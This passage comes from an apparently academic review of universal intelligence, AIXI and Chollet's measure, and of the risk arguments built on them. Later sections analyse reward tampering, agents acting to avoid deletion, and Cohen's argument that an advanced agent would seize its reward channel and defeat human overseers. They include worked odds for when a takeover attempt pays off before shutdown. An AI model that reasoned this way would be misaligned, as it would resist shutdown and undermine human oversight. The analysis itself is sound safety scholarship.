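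It is unclear where people belong on the scale. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) mention an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people and a simple table-based learning program tried to earn rewards in small artificial environments with three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments had a random structure that suits algorithms better than people, and they think the test departs a good deal from universal intelligence, so it is weak evidence about how people would score. But if people and a table-based learner did score about the same, the scale would be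 missing most of what has given people control over the planet.

### How little one complex world counts

The specialist's low score follows from a general limit. An agent's value in an environment is between 0 and 1, so the environment contributes at least 0 and at most its own weight:

0 ≤ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ) ≤ 2^(−K(μ))

Going from complete failure to perfection in an environment with a complexity of K bits therefore adds at most 2^(−K) to that part of the total. This is less than a millionth for 20 bits and less than 10⁻³⁰ for 100 bits.

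The laws of physics may fit into a short program, but an environment's program must also describe the world as one particular agent encounters it. It must specify where the agent's observations come from, what its actions do and what earns a reward. Picking out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, which alone reduces the environment's weight by a factor of about eight billion. Describing the machines, passwords and staff of a real office network would probably take far more bits.

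A high score is therefore not necessary for danger. The hacker could score close to zero and still break into any network on Earth. The systems in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment could also score very little. For example, a program that only does accounts could replace many workers, and so could one that only answers customers. Treating thousands of such programs as one large agent, as Carlsmith's definition of a system allows, would not raise the score much. In Legg and Hutter's measure, all the programs that describe environments and begin with the same n bits have a combined weight of at most 2^(−n). If every program for a world with offices and customers had to begin with the same 1,000 bits, mastering every job in all those worlds would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a number with about 300 zeros after the decimal point.

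This calculation treats each environment separately, which an agent cannot always do. An agent chooses its actions from its history alone, so it must act the same way in any two environments that have given it the same history. In the game with the $10 notes, the deadly version looks exactly like an honest version in which nobody has a gun until the player gives the 13th answer. A player who always refuses the 13th note survives the deadly game but loses $10 in the honest one, which has more weight because it is simpler. A change in behaviour can also help in several environments at once. If a hacking system succeeded because it was good at finding patterns in general, the same ability would raise its reward in many simple environments, and its score would rise by much more than 2^(−K).

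But a dangerous system need not have that ability. A table learner could have a superhuman hacking program attached that starts only after the agent has received a long stretch of input that hardly any environment except a world like ours would produce. Without that input, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary table learner. The two agents' scores can differ by no more than the combined weight of the environments that could produce the input, with each weight multiplied by the probability that the environment does so. That difference is tiny, so a harmless program and a very dangerous one could have practically the same score.

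### Whether a very high score implies danger

A defender of the measure can accept all this about low and middling scores and still argue that a very high score is a warning. To get close to the maximum, an agent must do well in nearly all the environments that carry much weight. There are far too many for its designers to supply a separate solution to each, so the agent must work out unfamiliar environments from its observations. Some of these environments would also be very demanding. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length and not on its running time, so a short program can contain a formidable opponent, such as a few pages of code that play perfect chess given unlimited time.

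An agent that could handle all this would need no special preparation for our world, because it could learn how computers, markets and people behave as it would learn any unfamiliar environment. Legg and Hutter cite proofs that AIXI converges to the best possible performance in every environment where a general agent can do so, and conclude that agents with very high universal intelligence are "extremely powerful and general". This generality helps in a contest for control, because when people change passwords, laws and tactics to regain control, an agent that learns quickly can adjust, as Kasparov could to new rules of chess.

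The agent would also need time to learn and some means of acting. A perfect learner that runs for only one minute, or that can only send chess moves to a screen, would not disempower anyone. Almost any measure of ability would have to be supplemented by these conditions, so they are not a particular objection to universal intelligence. The *International AI Safety Report* likewise treats capability and opportunity as separate conditions.

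It is harder to infer from a near-maximum score that an agent can learn our world. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a program can come arbitrarily close to the maximum score without learning anything. The program uses a stored list of what AIXI would do in every possible situation during the first k steps, then repeats a single action forever. If k is large enough, the rewards after step k are too small to matter, so the program scores close to the maximum even though it is useless after that step.

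Nobody could build such a program for a large k. If the environment can send only four different signals in each cycle, a table that covers 100 cycles needs more than 10⁶⁰ entries. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the weaker claim that any agent people could build with a near-maximal score would have to be a powerful general learner. That claim is plausible, but it depends on what engineers can build as well as on the definition. Giant tables don't trouble Legg and Hutter, who reply to the philosopher Ned Block's example of one that could pass for a person in conversation by saying that they care only how well a machine works.

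Even the maximum score does not guarantee success in any particular complex environment. The best player of the $10 game, for example, answers "yes" in the 13th round and gets shot. The maximum is the best possible average over all environments, and our world contributes very little to it. A near-maximal score would be a strong reason for concern about a real machine, but it would not prove that the machine could defeat us.

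### The choice of reference machine

Researchers call the universal machine that runs the programs the reference machine. Changing the machine can add a few bits to a string's complexity, which hardly matters when the string has a trillion digits. But universal intelligence uses complexity as an exponent, so adding ten bits to an environment's shortest program divides the environment's weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

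Eight years later, Hutter and Jan Leike showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect an agent's score. They describe an environment in which one opening action leads to the maximum reward forever and another leads to no reward ever. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the rest among all other environments. Any agent that starts with the first of these actions scores more than 0.999, however badly it acts afterwards, and any agent that starts with the second scores less than 0.001. The machine is still universal, because it can run every program.

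Leike and Hutter also prove, more generally, that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can be given a score arbitrarily close to the maximum by choosing a suitable reference machine. AIXI can score close to zero if the machine used for scoring differs from the one used to define AIXI. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". A high score is therefore no evidence of danger until the reference machine is specified.

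These machines are contrived and nobody would choose them, but ruling them out requires some way of telling a contrived machine from a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines can simulate one another. The calculation required a stable distribution over machines, and none exists. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine with a short program, and that the standard machine can imitate with a program just as short. But then someone has to choose the standard machine. Allowing even ten bits also leaves room for large distortions. The 99.9% machine needs only about ten extra bits to run any ordinary program, because dividing a weight by 1,000 is equivalent to adding about ten bits.

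Legg later favoured choosing the reference machine deliberately. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that the machine is a "free parameter" and an unresolved part of the theory. Since human intelligence matters to people, he suggested a machine that emphasises the kinds of environment people live in. Legg and Veness had already considered a complex reference machine modelled on the real world, so that each challenge would be as likely in the test as in the real world.

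Building a description of the world into the reference machine is the best answer to the complaint that the measure gives our world almost no weight. A short program can then specify an office network, and skill at dealing with that network earns a substantial score. But this makes the measure much less universal. Legg and Hutter had suggested keeping the reference machine simple so that nobody could build their own preferences into it, and a machine that contains a model of human society is far from simple. Chollet, who rejects a universal scale, accepts from the start that someone must choose the tasks.

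Weighting tasks by how often they occur in real life would still not measure danger. People read timetables and answer messages every day, but hardly anyone ever has to break into the control system of a power grid, so the break-in would get very little weight even though it confers far more power. One could instead weight each task by the power it brings. The formula would keep the same form, but its weights would come from Carlsmith's list of power-conferring tasks, so the measure of danger would depend on that list.

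### The appeal to simplicity

The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to the weights for a different reason in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They welcome the attempt to define intelligence as good decision-making across many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies, and people combine into families, firms and nations, so simplicity and complexity exist side by side. They also find the word "simplicity" vague, and doubt that people, or even superintelligent machines, would agree on what it means.

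Dominitz and Manski question whether scientists need to prefer one hypothesis at all. Milton Friedman advised scientists to choose among equally well-supported hypotheses by simplicity and fruitfulness, though he admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary. Dominitz and Manski reply that a scientist could instead report what each plausible hypothesis predicts. They accept that simplicity is useful in machine learning, where it can make computation easier and help predictions hold up on new data. But they cite Tom Sterkenburg's work showing that the argument for this use does not assume that the truth is simple.

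The word "simple" is not vague here, because Kolmogorov complexity gives it an exact meaning once the reference machine is fixed, though the choice of machine remains a problem. Some preference for simplicity is also unavoidable if the weights are to have a finite sum. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number of bits, while infinitely many lie above it, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows. They need not halve with each additional bit, however, since a much slower decline would also give a finite sum and would make complex environments count for more.

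Decision theory usually begins by discarding every option that some alternative matches in all circumstances and beats in at least one. This test needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter prove that it would not eliminate any agents. If two agents behave differently, then for each of them there is a computable environment that leads both to the point where their actions first differ, then rewards that agent forever and the other never. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment, so any overall ranking has to come from the weights.

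Dominitz and Manski's objection therefore remains strong when the concern is danger. A researcher comparing learning algorithms may reasonably want them to do well on simple problems, whether or not the universe is simple. But an average over hypothetical worlds is less useful for assessing a threat to humanity, because the system will act in this world, which people already know a great deal about.

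### Practical approximations

Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, any usable test of universal intelligence has to be an approximation. A related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, predates Legg and Hutter's paper. It asks people or machines to complete sequences of letters whose complexity the designers have calculated. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The harder sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because two patterns alternate. The test avoids uncomputability by using Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, which takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. Calculating this measure still takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs.

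Legg and Hutter report that the C-test gave sensible results with people. Their main criticism is that the test is passive, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". This limitation matters even more for disempowerment, which depends on what a system can bring about. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) extends the approach by proposing a C-test that uses large language models as its reference.

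Legg and Veness approximated the interactive measure itself and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Their method avoids calculating complexity altogether. If a computer writes programs by choosing bits at random, a particular program of n bits turns up with probability 2^(−n). Simple environments therefore appear more often without anyone having to weight them. The agent's estimated score is its average reward over N such programs:

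estimated Υ(π) = (1/N) × (total reward in program 1 + … + total reward in program N)

The programs were in BF, a minimal programming language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces random symbols. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle, since no procedure can always determine whether a program will eventually stop. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. They ran each program once normally and once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

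Legg and Veness tested a random agent, an agent that only tracks the average reward of each action, three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning method, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in the order they expected, from the random agent up to MC-AIXI. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost some of its advantage because it learned slowly, while the order of the others stayed the same. Giving MC-AIXI more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

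The results also give some support to the hope that reasonable reference machines produce similar rankings. Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols, the order of rewards and observations, and the computing limit, and the results stayed much the same. But these were small changes to a single machine, and Legg and Veness describe their experiment as only one data point. Their findings are compatible with Leike and Hutter's proof that some changes to the reference machine do alter the ranking.

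AIQ is therefore measurable, at least for small learning programs, and someone could calculate it before deploying a system. The test goes beyond trivial puzzles. A substantial share of the sampled environments came from programs of 20 symbols or more, and many programs of 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. But random programs of this length do not contain people to persuade or networks to break into, and none of the agents in the experiment could have done either. To use AIQ as a proxy for danger, researchers would have to show that higher scores go with greater ability at tasks that confer power, using systems that have such abilities.

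Legg's own proposal for recognising AGI does not use the formula. He told Patel that he would give a system a broad set of tests covering what people can typically do, then ask people to look for a cognitive task that they could do but the system could not. If they tried hard and found none, he would conclude that the system had probably reached human level.

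## AIXI, the ideal agent, and the risk arguments built on it

AIXI gets the highest possible score for universal intelligence. Writers on risk use it as an example of an extremely capable agent whose behaviour follows from one equation, and seldom use it to measure anything. They can try to work out from the equation how AIXI would act, whereas they have to guess how a real system would act if it became far more capable.

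### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes it as a combination of two older theories. Decision theory covers how to act when one knows the probability of each outcome. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies probabilities when one does not know them in advance.

Suppose the agent has reached cycle k and will run until cycle m. AIXI's next action is

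aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits, and the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbol "arg max(aₖ)" picks out the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible. In practice, one decision would go like this:

1. List every program that, with the agent's past actions as input, outputs exactly the observations and rewards that the agent has received.
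2. Give each program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ).
3. Run the programs forward on every possible sequence of actions up to cycle m, and add up the rewards.
4. Work backwards from cycle m, assuming that at each later cycle the agent will take the best action given what it has seen by then.
5. Take the action with the highest weighted average reward.

The environment then responds, and AIXI drops every program that predicted a different response. It has no other way of learning.

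Suppose an agent has a red button and a blue one. It has pressed red three times and received a reward of 0.5 each time, and only two programs fit this history. In both programs, red always gives 0.5. Blue always gives 0 in the 10-bit program and 1 in the 12-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%.

If only one cycle remains, red earns 0.5 and blue earns 0.2 on average, so AIXI presses red. With more cycles left, AIXI also considers what it could learn. One press of blue shows which program is right, and AIXI can press the better button from then on. Over n cycles, always pressing red earns 0.5n. Trying blue first earns an average of 0.2 × n + 0.8 × 0.5 × (n − 1), or 0.6n − 0.4.

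| Cycles left | Always red | Blue first, then the better button | AIXI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Red |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Red |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Blue |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 | Blue |

The agent experiments because information is worth more when there is more time to use it, not because anyone programmed it to be curious. This matters for the argument about reward below.

### What Hutter proved, and what he did not

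AIXI earns the highest average reward over all computable environments, but this is nearly true by definition, and the average depends on the choice of reference machine. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, states a more informative theorem in *2006* (2007) about how well an agent of this type does in each environment separately. If some agent could eventually do as well, on average, in every environment in a class as one that knew the true environment from the start, then an agent that weights the environments in that class and plans as AIXI does will also eventually do that well in all of them.

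The class of all computable environments does not meet this condition, because the same first action can earn the maximum reward forever in one environment and rule out all reward in another. AIXI is therefore not guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment. Hutter qualifies his claims accordingly. His 2003 paper offers "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) he still claims only conditionally that optimality theorems carry over to the full model.

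No computer can run AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, and it could not always tell which of them would run forever without producing their next output. Planning would be infeasible even with a short list of programs. With ten actions and ten possible responses per cycle, the next 20 cycles could go 10⁴⁰ ways.

Hutter's survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm, because it is only "limit-computable": a computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody could tell when it had settled. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI may be even harder to compute than that unless one accepts a small error.

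### Great ability and arbitrary goals

AIXI's equation adds up rewards without restricting what earns them, so the same agent would cure diseases or cause them, depending on which produced reward. AIXI therefore gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be kind. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) considers three ways in which greater intelligence might make a system more benevolent. The system might find that kindness serves its existing goals, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. Fox and Shulman argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless someone deliberately designs for it.

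AIXI's equation has no term for anyone's welfare, so it would treat people well only as long as that brought the most reward. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox's point that this kind of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent, which people may not be able to do with a superintelligence. AIXI also has no lasting disposition, because it works out its best action afresh in every cycle, so even a long record of good behaviour would not commit it to continuing.

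A machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals even if it were unable to question them. Some people might say that AIXI is not fully intelligent for this reason, because real intelligence includes asking whether one's goals are worth pursuing. AIXI cannot settle that dispute about the word, but withholding the word from such a machine gives little reason to worry less about it.

"Any goal" is slightly too strong, though, because AIXI pursues a reward signal, which is just a number that arrives at an input. To make AIXI produce paperclips, someone would have to connect a paperclip counter to that input. AIXI would then try to get high readings from the counter, which might not require making any paperclips.

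### Agents that can alter their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which stands for any means of changing the inputs the agent receives. The agent can program the box to replace each reward with the maximum, 1.

Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it has the box and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than P, because the agent earns 1 per cycle if the box is real. Not using it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes that the agent would earn the maximum in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

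P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. If honest work yields 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau compare this reward-seeking agent with three others. A goal-seeking agent will use the box to fake observations that show it has reached its goal, and a prediction-seeking agent will use it to make its inputs predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone in the long run, because fake observations would teach it nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau point out that the comparison with drug addiction is imperfect, because the reward-seeking agent needs to overwrite only the reward and can still reason and receive information.

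An agent that can give itself perfect reward, and that nothing can harm, has no reason to interfere with anyone. The second half of the paper removes this protection by placing the agent's code in the environment, where other things can change it. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that sets its own reward to zero. The agent then receives the maximum reward exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

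This equivalence holds for an agent that already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau assume, without proof, that a learning agent would come to behave the same way. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs. Survival also need not involve conquest, since the ways they mention that a goal-seeking agent might reach safety include hiding and negotiating as well as eliminating threats. They also show that a survival-seeking agent can become too timid. Once it is sufficiently convinced that an action leads to its deletion, it never tries that action again, even if the action has since become safe and useful. Orseau had earlier used the same proof method on AIXI.

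According to the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard responded to Ring and Orseau by proposing that designers define an agent's goal in terms of its model of the world rather than its inputs. A person might refuse an electrode that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres because it would damage the health and relationships they care about now. Hibbard's agent would likewise predict that faking its inputs would not improve the world.

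Hibbard's proposal requires the agent's model to be accurate, but he argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as shooting itself because it mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. The proposal shows that tampering with reward comes from how designers specify the goal, and that great ability alone does not produce it. An agent built this way could still be unsafe, since someone could give it a harmful goal.

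### From tampering to takeover

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would seize control of its reward and that humanity would lose the resulting contest. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

He begins by giving the developers an advantage that no real developer has. A magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses then explain everything that the agent has seen. On the *box hypothesis*, its reward is the number on the box. On the *camera hypothesis*, its reward is whatever number the camera sees. An agent that was sure of the box hypothesis would try to improve the world. Cohen makes six assumptions about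 what a very advanced agent would do instead:

1. It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out overwhelmingly biased towards the box hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses at a small cost compared with what it might gain.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward.
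6. It will probably beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

AIXI meets the first two assumptions by construction. It considers every program that fits its history, and it tries the blue button when the information is worth the reward it might give up. Cohen expects advanced trained agents to do something similar, because they will face unfamiliar tasks. His example is a system that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of new video games. To do well, it must quickly work out what earns points in each game, test its guesses and use what it learns.

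Whether the third assumption holds depends on the agent's task. In AIXI's terms, it depends on how much longer the camera program is than the box program. If it is three bits longer, it has an eighth of the weight, and a test may be worthwhile. If it is 30 bits longer, it has about a billionth of the weight, and the agent will probably never run the test. Cohen thinks a chess program would be in the second case, because "I am on Earth, and a computer there is running this game" is far more complicated than "I win by checkmate". But an agent that works with computers and cameras needs a detailed model of them anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity.

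The agent can test the hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis. From then on, its best plan is to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody ever interferes. If more resources would raise the probability of permanent maximum reward, even from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, the agent has a reason to take them, perhaps to defend against comets, so there is no natural point at which to stop. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the resulting conflict with people as a competition for energy, in which the agent would leave them none to grow food. Writing for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent.

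### Replies to Cohen's argument

Developers could try to teach the agent that the paper does not count by covering the camera during training and pressing a button that marks the reward as invalid. Cohen answers that a slightly longer camera hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees except when someone presses the button, would still fit. Enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too improbable to test, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

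Cohen's interviewers ask why the agent would not just change a number in its own memory, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would still have to secure the computer against them. Ring and Orseau had already made the same step from faking rewards to needing to survive.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* raises a deeper objection. In training, reward determines which behaviour the developers' algorithm strengthens, and the resulting system need not have any concept of reward, let alone want it. The interviewers compare this to breeding from whichever puppy in a litter does a trick best. The descendants will be good at the trick, but they need not know that anyone was choosing between them. Evolution seems to be a real example, since it selected people for leaving descendants, yet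 few people make that their goal.

Cohen's first answer is that evolution is slow and responds only to what actually happens, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could predict such novelties and correct for them beforehand. His second answer is that any agent that has to discover its goal as it works must treat some observations as evidence about that goal. These might be the score for a video game player or a user's praise for a chatbot. They reach the agent through physical equipment it can interfere with, whether or not anyone calls them reward.

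His second answer is stronger, but it covers only agents that learn their goals while they work. A system that acquired a fixed goal in training and no longer looks for evidence about it has no such evidence to corrupt. Cohen could reply that this system is less flexible, which is probably true for some tasks. The system might also be dangerous for other reasons, but his argument would not show that.

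The interviewers also suggest that other AI systems could guard the agent. Cohen doubts this because the guards would want to control their own rewards too. The most advanced agent could offer to arrange maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Cohen's argument works only if the guards are long-term reward maximisers, so it gives no reason to expect a system trained in some other way to accept the offer.

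Cohen does not claim that these outcomes are unavoidable, and he has designed agents that do not meet his assumptions. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards has little to gain from experiments. An agent could also work in a sealed room with a human operator and count only the rewards it receives before the operator leaves, so it would gain nothing from events outside. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by its worst result under any reasonably plausible hypothesis, and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. Cohen prefers that developers train systems to imitate people and avoid other approaches.

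### An agent outside its world

AIXI is not part of the environment it acts on, a defect that makes it a strange model for arguments about survival. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a game from outside and so can think of himself as a single unchanging thing, with Emmy, who is playing real life and is part of the world she is trying to improve.

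Like Alexei, AIXI acts on its environment from outside. It could learn that rewards stop after a power cut, because a program can describe an environment that gives no reward from then on. But in every such program, an agent outside the environment goes on choosing actions and receiving zeros. No program describes the agent's own decision-making ending, or changing because an engineer has rewritten it. AIXI also cannot represent an exact copy of itself, because it considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer can simulate AIXI.

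Carlsmith's argument requires an agent with strategic awareness, which would include understanding what it means to be switched off. AIXI understands this less well than an ordinary person does, because it doesn't model itself as part of its environment. Ring and Orseau address this by putting the agent's code into the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment still runs the code.

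The most direct repair is to have the agent predict both its actions and its observations, treating them as a single history that one program might have produced. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and prove that it can fail at a trivial task. If the environment just repeats the agent's last action back to it, then for some sequences of actions joint AIXI never learns to predict those repetitions reliably.

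Those sequences are uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter chose them to cause problems. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also prove that a small correction, rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1, lets it learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops another embedded framework for settings with several learning agents, treats joint AIXI as an example of what goes wrong rather than a proposed solution.

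Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed. It expands the possible environments to include programs that can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what such programs will do. This allows the agent's hypotheses to describe the agent itself. Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate than the original. But it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself, and self-improvement is central to Good's and Bostrom's arguments. Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as about the world, and plans only one step ahead. Orseau and Ring went further and described an agent as just a collection of bits in the universe's computation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions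 can explain much about intelligence.

### What carries over to trained systems

Computable approximations of AIXI, such as MC-AIXI, which Legg and Veness tested, also accept any reward signal, so the separation of ability from goals does not depend on unlimited computing power. Genewein and colleagues call the existing approximations impractical, but they take them as a sign that universal intelligence can increase continuously with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms. Fox and Shulman's conclusion therefore applies to some agents that a computer can run. However, some combinations of ability and goal may be harder to train than others, since training shapes both at once.

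AIXI's ability to find the best plan does not carry over to trained systems. AIXI evaluates every possible sequence of actions, including any that would lead to a successful takeover. A trained system might never find such a sequence, or might find one and fail to carry it out. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.9 per cycle, a successful takeover yields 1, and a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown. If the rewards from honest work would last as long as those from a successful takeover, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds 90%. Cohen similarly doubts that moderately advanced agents would misbehave, since people would switch them off.

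The answer changes if people are going to switch the system off anyway. If it has 100 cycles left, honest work will earn it a reward of 90. If a takeover would bring a million cycles of maximum reward, the attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000. A fairly weak system could then have a reason to try, though it would probably fail. But this holds only if the system values reward a million cycles away as much as reward now. If it counts only the rewards in its present session, as in Cohen's sealed room, the million cycles are worth nothing to it, so how far ahead a system plans can matter more here than how intelligent it is.

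Many trained systems also use reward differently. AIXI receives reward throughout its life and chooses every action to get more of it. By Cohen's account, the original ChatGPT learned from ratings that its developers supplied in training, and its users could not enter rewards during a conversation. A system like that has no reward input to seize while it is running. It might still have learned to seek praise or to complete tasks at any cost, but this would not follow from AIXI's equation.

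AIXI therefore contributes to the risk arguments mainly by showing that one agent can, without contradiction, combine great ability, long-term planning and complete indifference to human welfare. Anyone who expects intelligence to bring benevolence needs a further reason. AIXI is much less useful as a premise about capability. It is a single ideal agent, so it provides no threshold for real ones, and the imaginary hacker with one superhuman skill barely resembles it. To tell whether a particular system would behave as Cohen fears, we would need to know what it learned to pursue, how far ahead it plans and what it could do to the people who supervise it.

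## Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

Universal intelligence depends only on the rewards an agent earns, so an agent that looks up stored answers scores the same as one that works out those answers for itself. Chollet thinks this misses what is worth measuring. He treats intelligence as a process and skill as its product. The Decoder reports that he has since compared having a skill to driving on existing roads, and intelligence to building roads to new places. A system with many skills can do a lot without being able to acquire new ones. This could matter for disempowerment, because people resisting an AI system would try to put it in situations its existing skills didn't cover.

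### How developers can buy skill

In 1973 the AI pioneer Allen Newell listed the abilities that chess involves, among them perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. Researchers assumed that a champion program would need these abilities too. Deep Blue won by taking shortcuts, and Chollet says researchers learned from its success how to build a chess program but little about human thought.

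Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with data. An engineer might solve a puzzle from an intelligence test and write the solution into a program. The program would then pass, but he considers it no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a mathematician's proof. Similarly, more data makes the lookup program described earlier better at its one game but no better at generalising, because that depends on how the program judges similarity. Varied tasks can also require impractical amounts of data. Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough to teach a neural network to drive by plain supervised learning.

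He uses this argument to answer the common complaint that critics of AI keep changing their standard for intelligence. Whenever a machine masters a task that people had thought required intelligence, these critics reply that the task did not require it after all. Chollet thinks the original mistake was to take the skill as proof of intelligence. In his view, no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

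Chollet also grades systems by how far they generalise beyond situations they have already encountered. A program that checks every possible position in noughts and crosses does not generalise, because no position is new to it. A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs shows *local* generalisation. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make coffee would show *broad* generalisation, since its makers could not have foreseen every kitchen. *Extreme* generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and perhaps some other animals, had reached this grade.

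### No Free Lunch and the choice of scope

The No Free Lunch theorem says that any two learning or optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. For example, suppose a program sees the first two symbols in a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, the third symbol is 0 half the time whatever came before it, so every prediction rule is right half the time. A rule can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and the rule suits the likely ones.

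Chollet concludes from the no free lunch theorem that every learner needs assumptions about its problems. People are born with some, such as the expectation that objects persist when out of sight, and he thinks these let them learn quickly. But the theorem does not rule out a universal scale of intelligence, because it applies only when all problems count equally, and Chollet himself points out that the problems found in our universe do not meet this condition. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by giving simpler environments more weight. Any universal scale has to favour some problems over others, and the theorem does not determine which.

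Chollet also supports his choice of human tasks by comparing intelligence with physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and basketball would probably correlate, so researchers could calculate a general fitness factor, but even a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thought has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse at finding the longest route than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, three-dimensional ones much less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Intelligence tests do not reveal such limits because they include only tasks that people can do.

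Chollet defines every measurement of intelligence relative to a scope, the set of tasks it covers, and recommends a scope that matches human experience. He says the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and that human tasks are the only ones researchers can sensibly assess at present.

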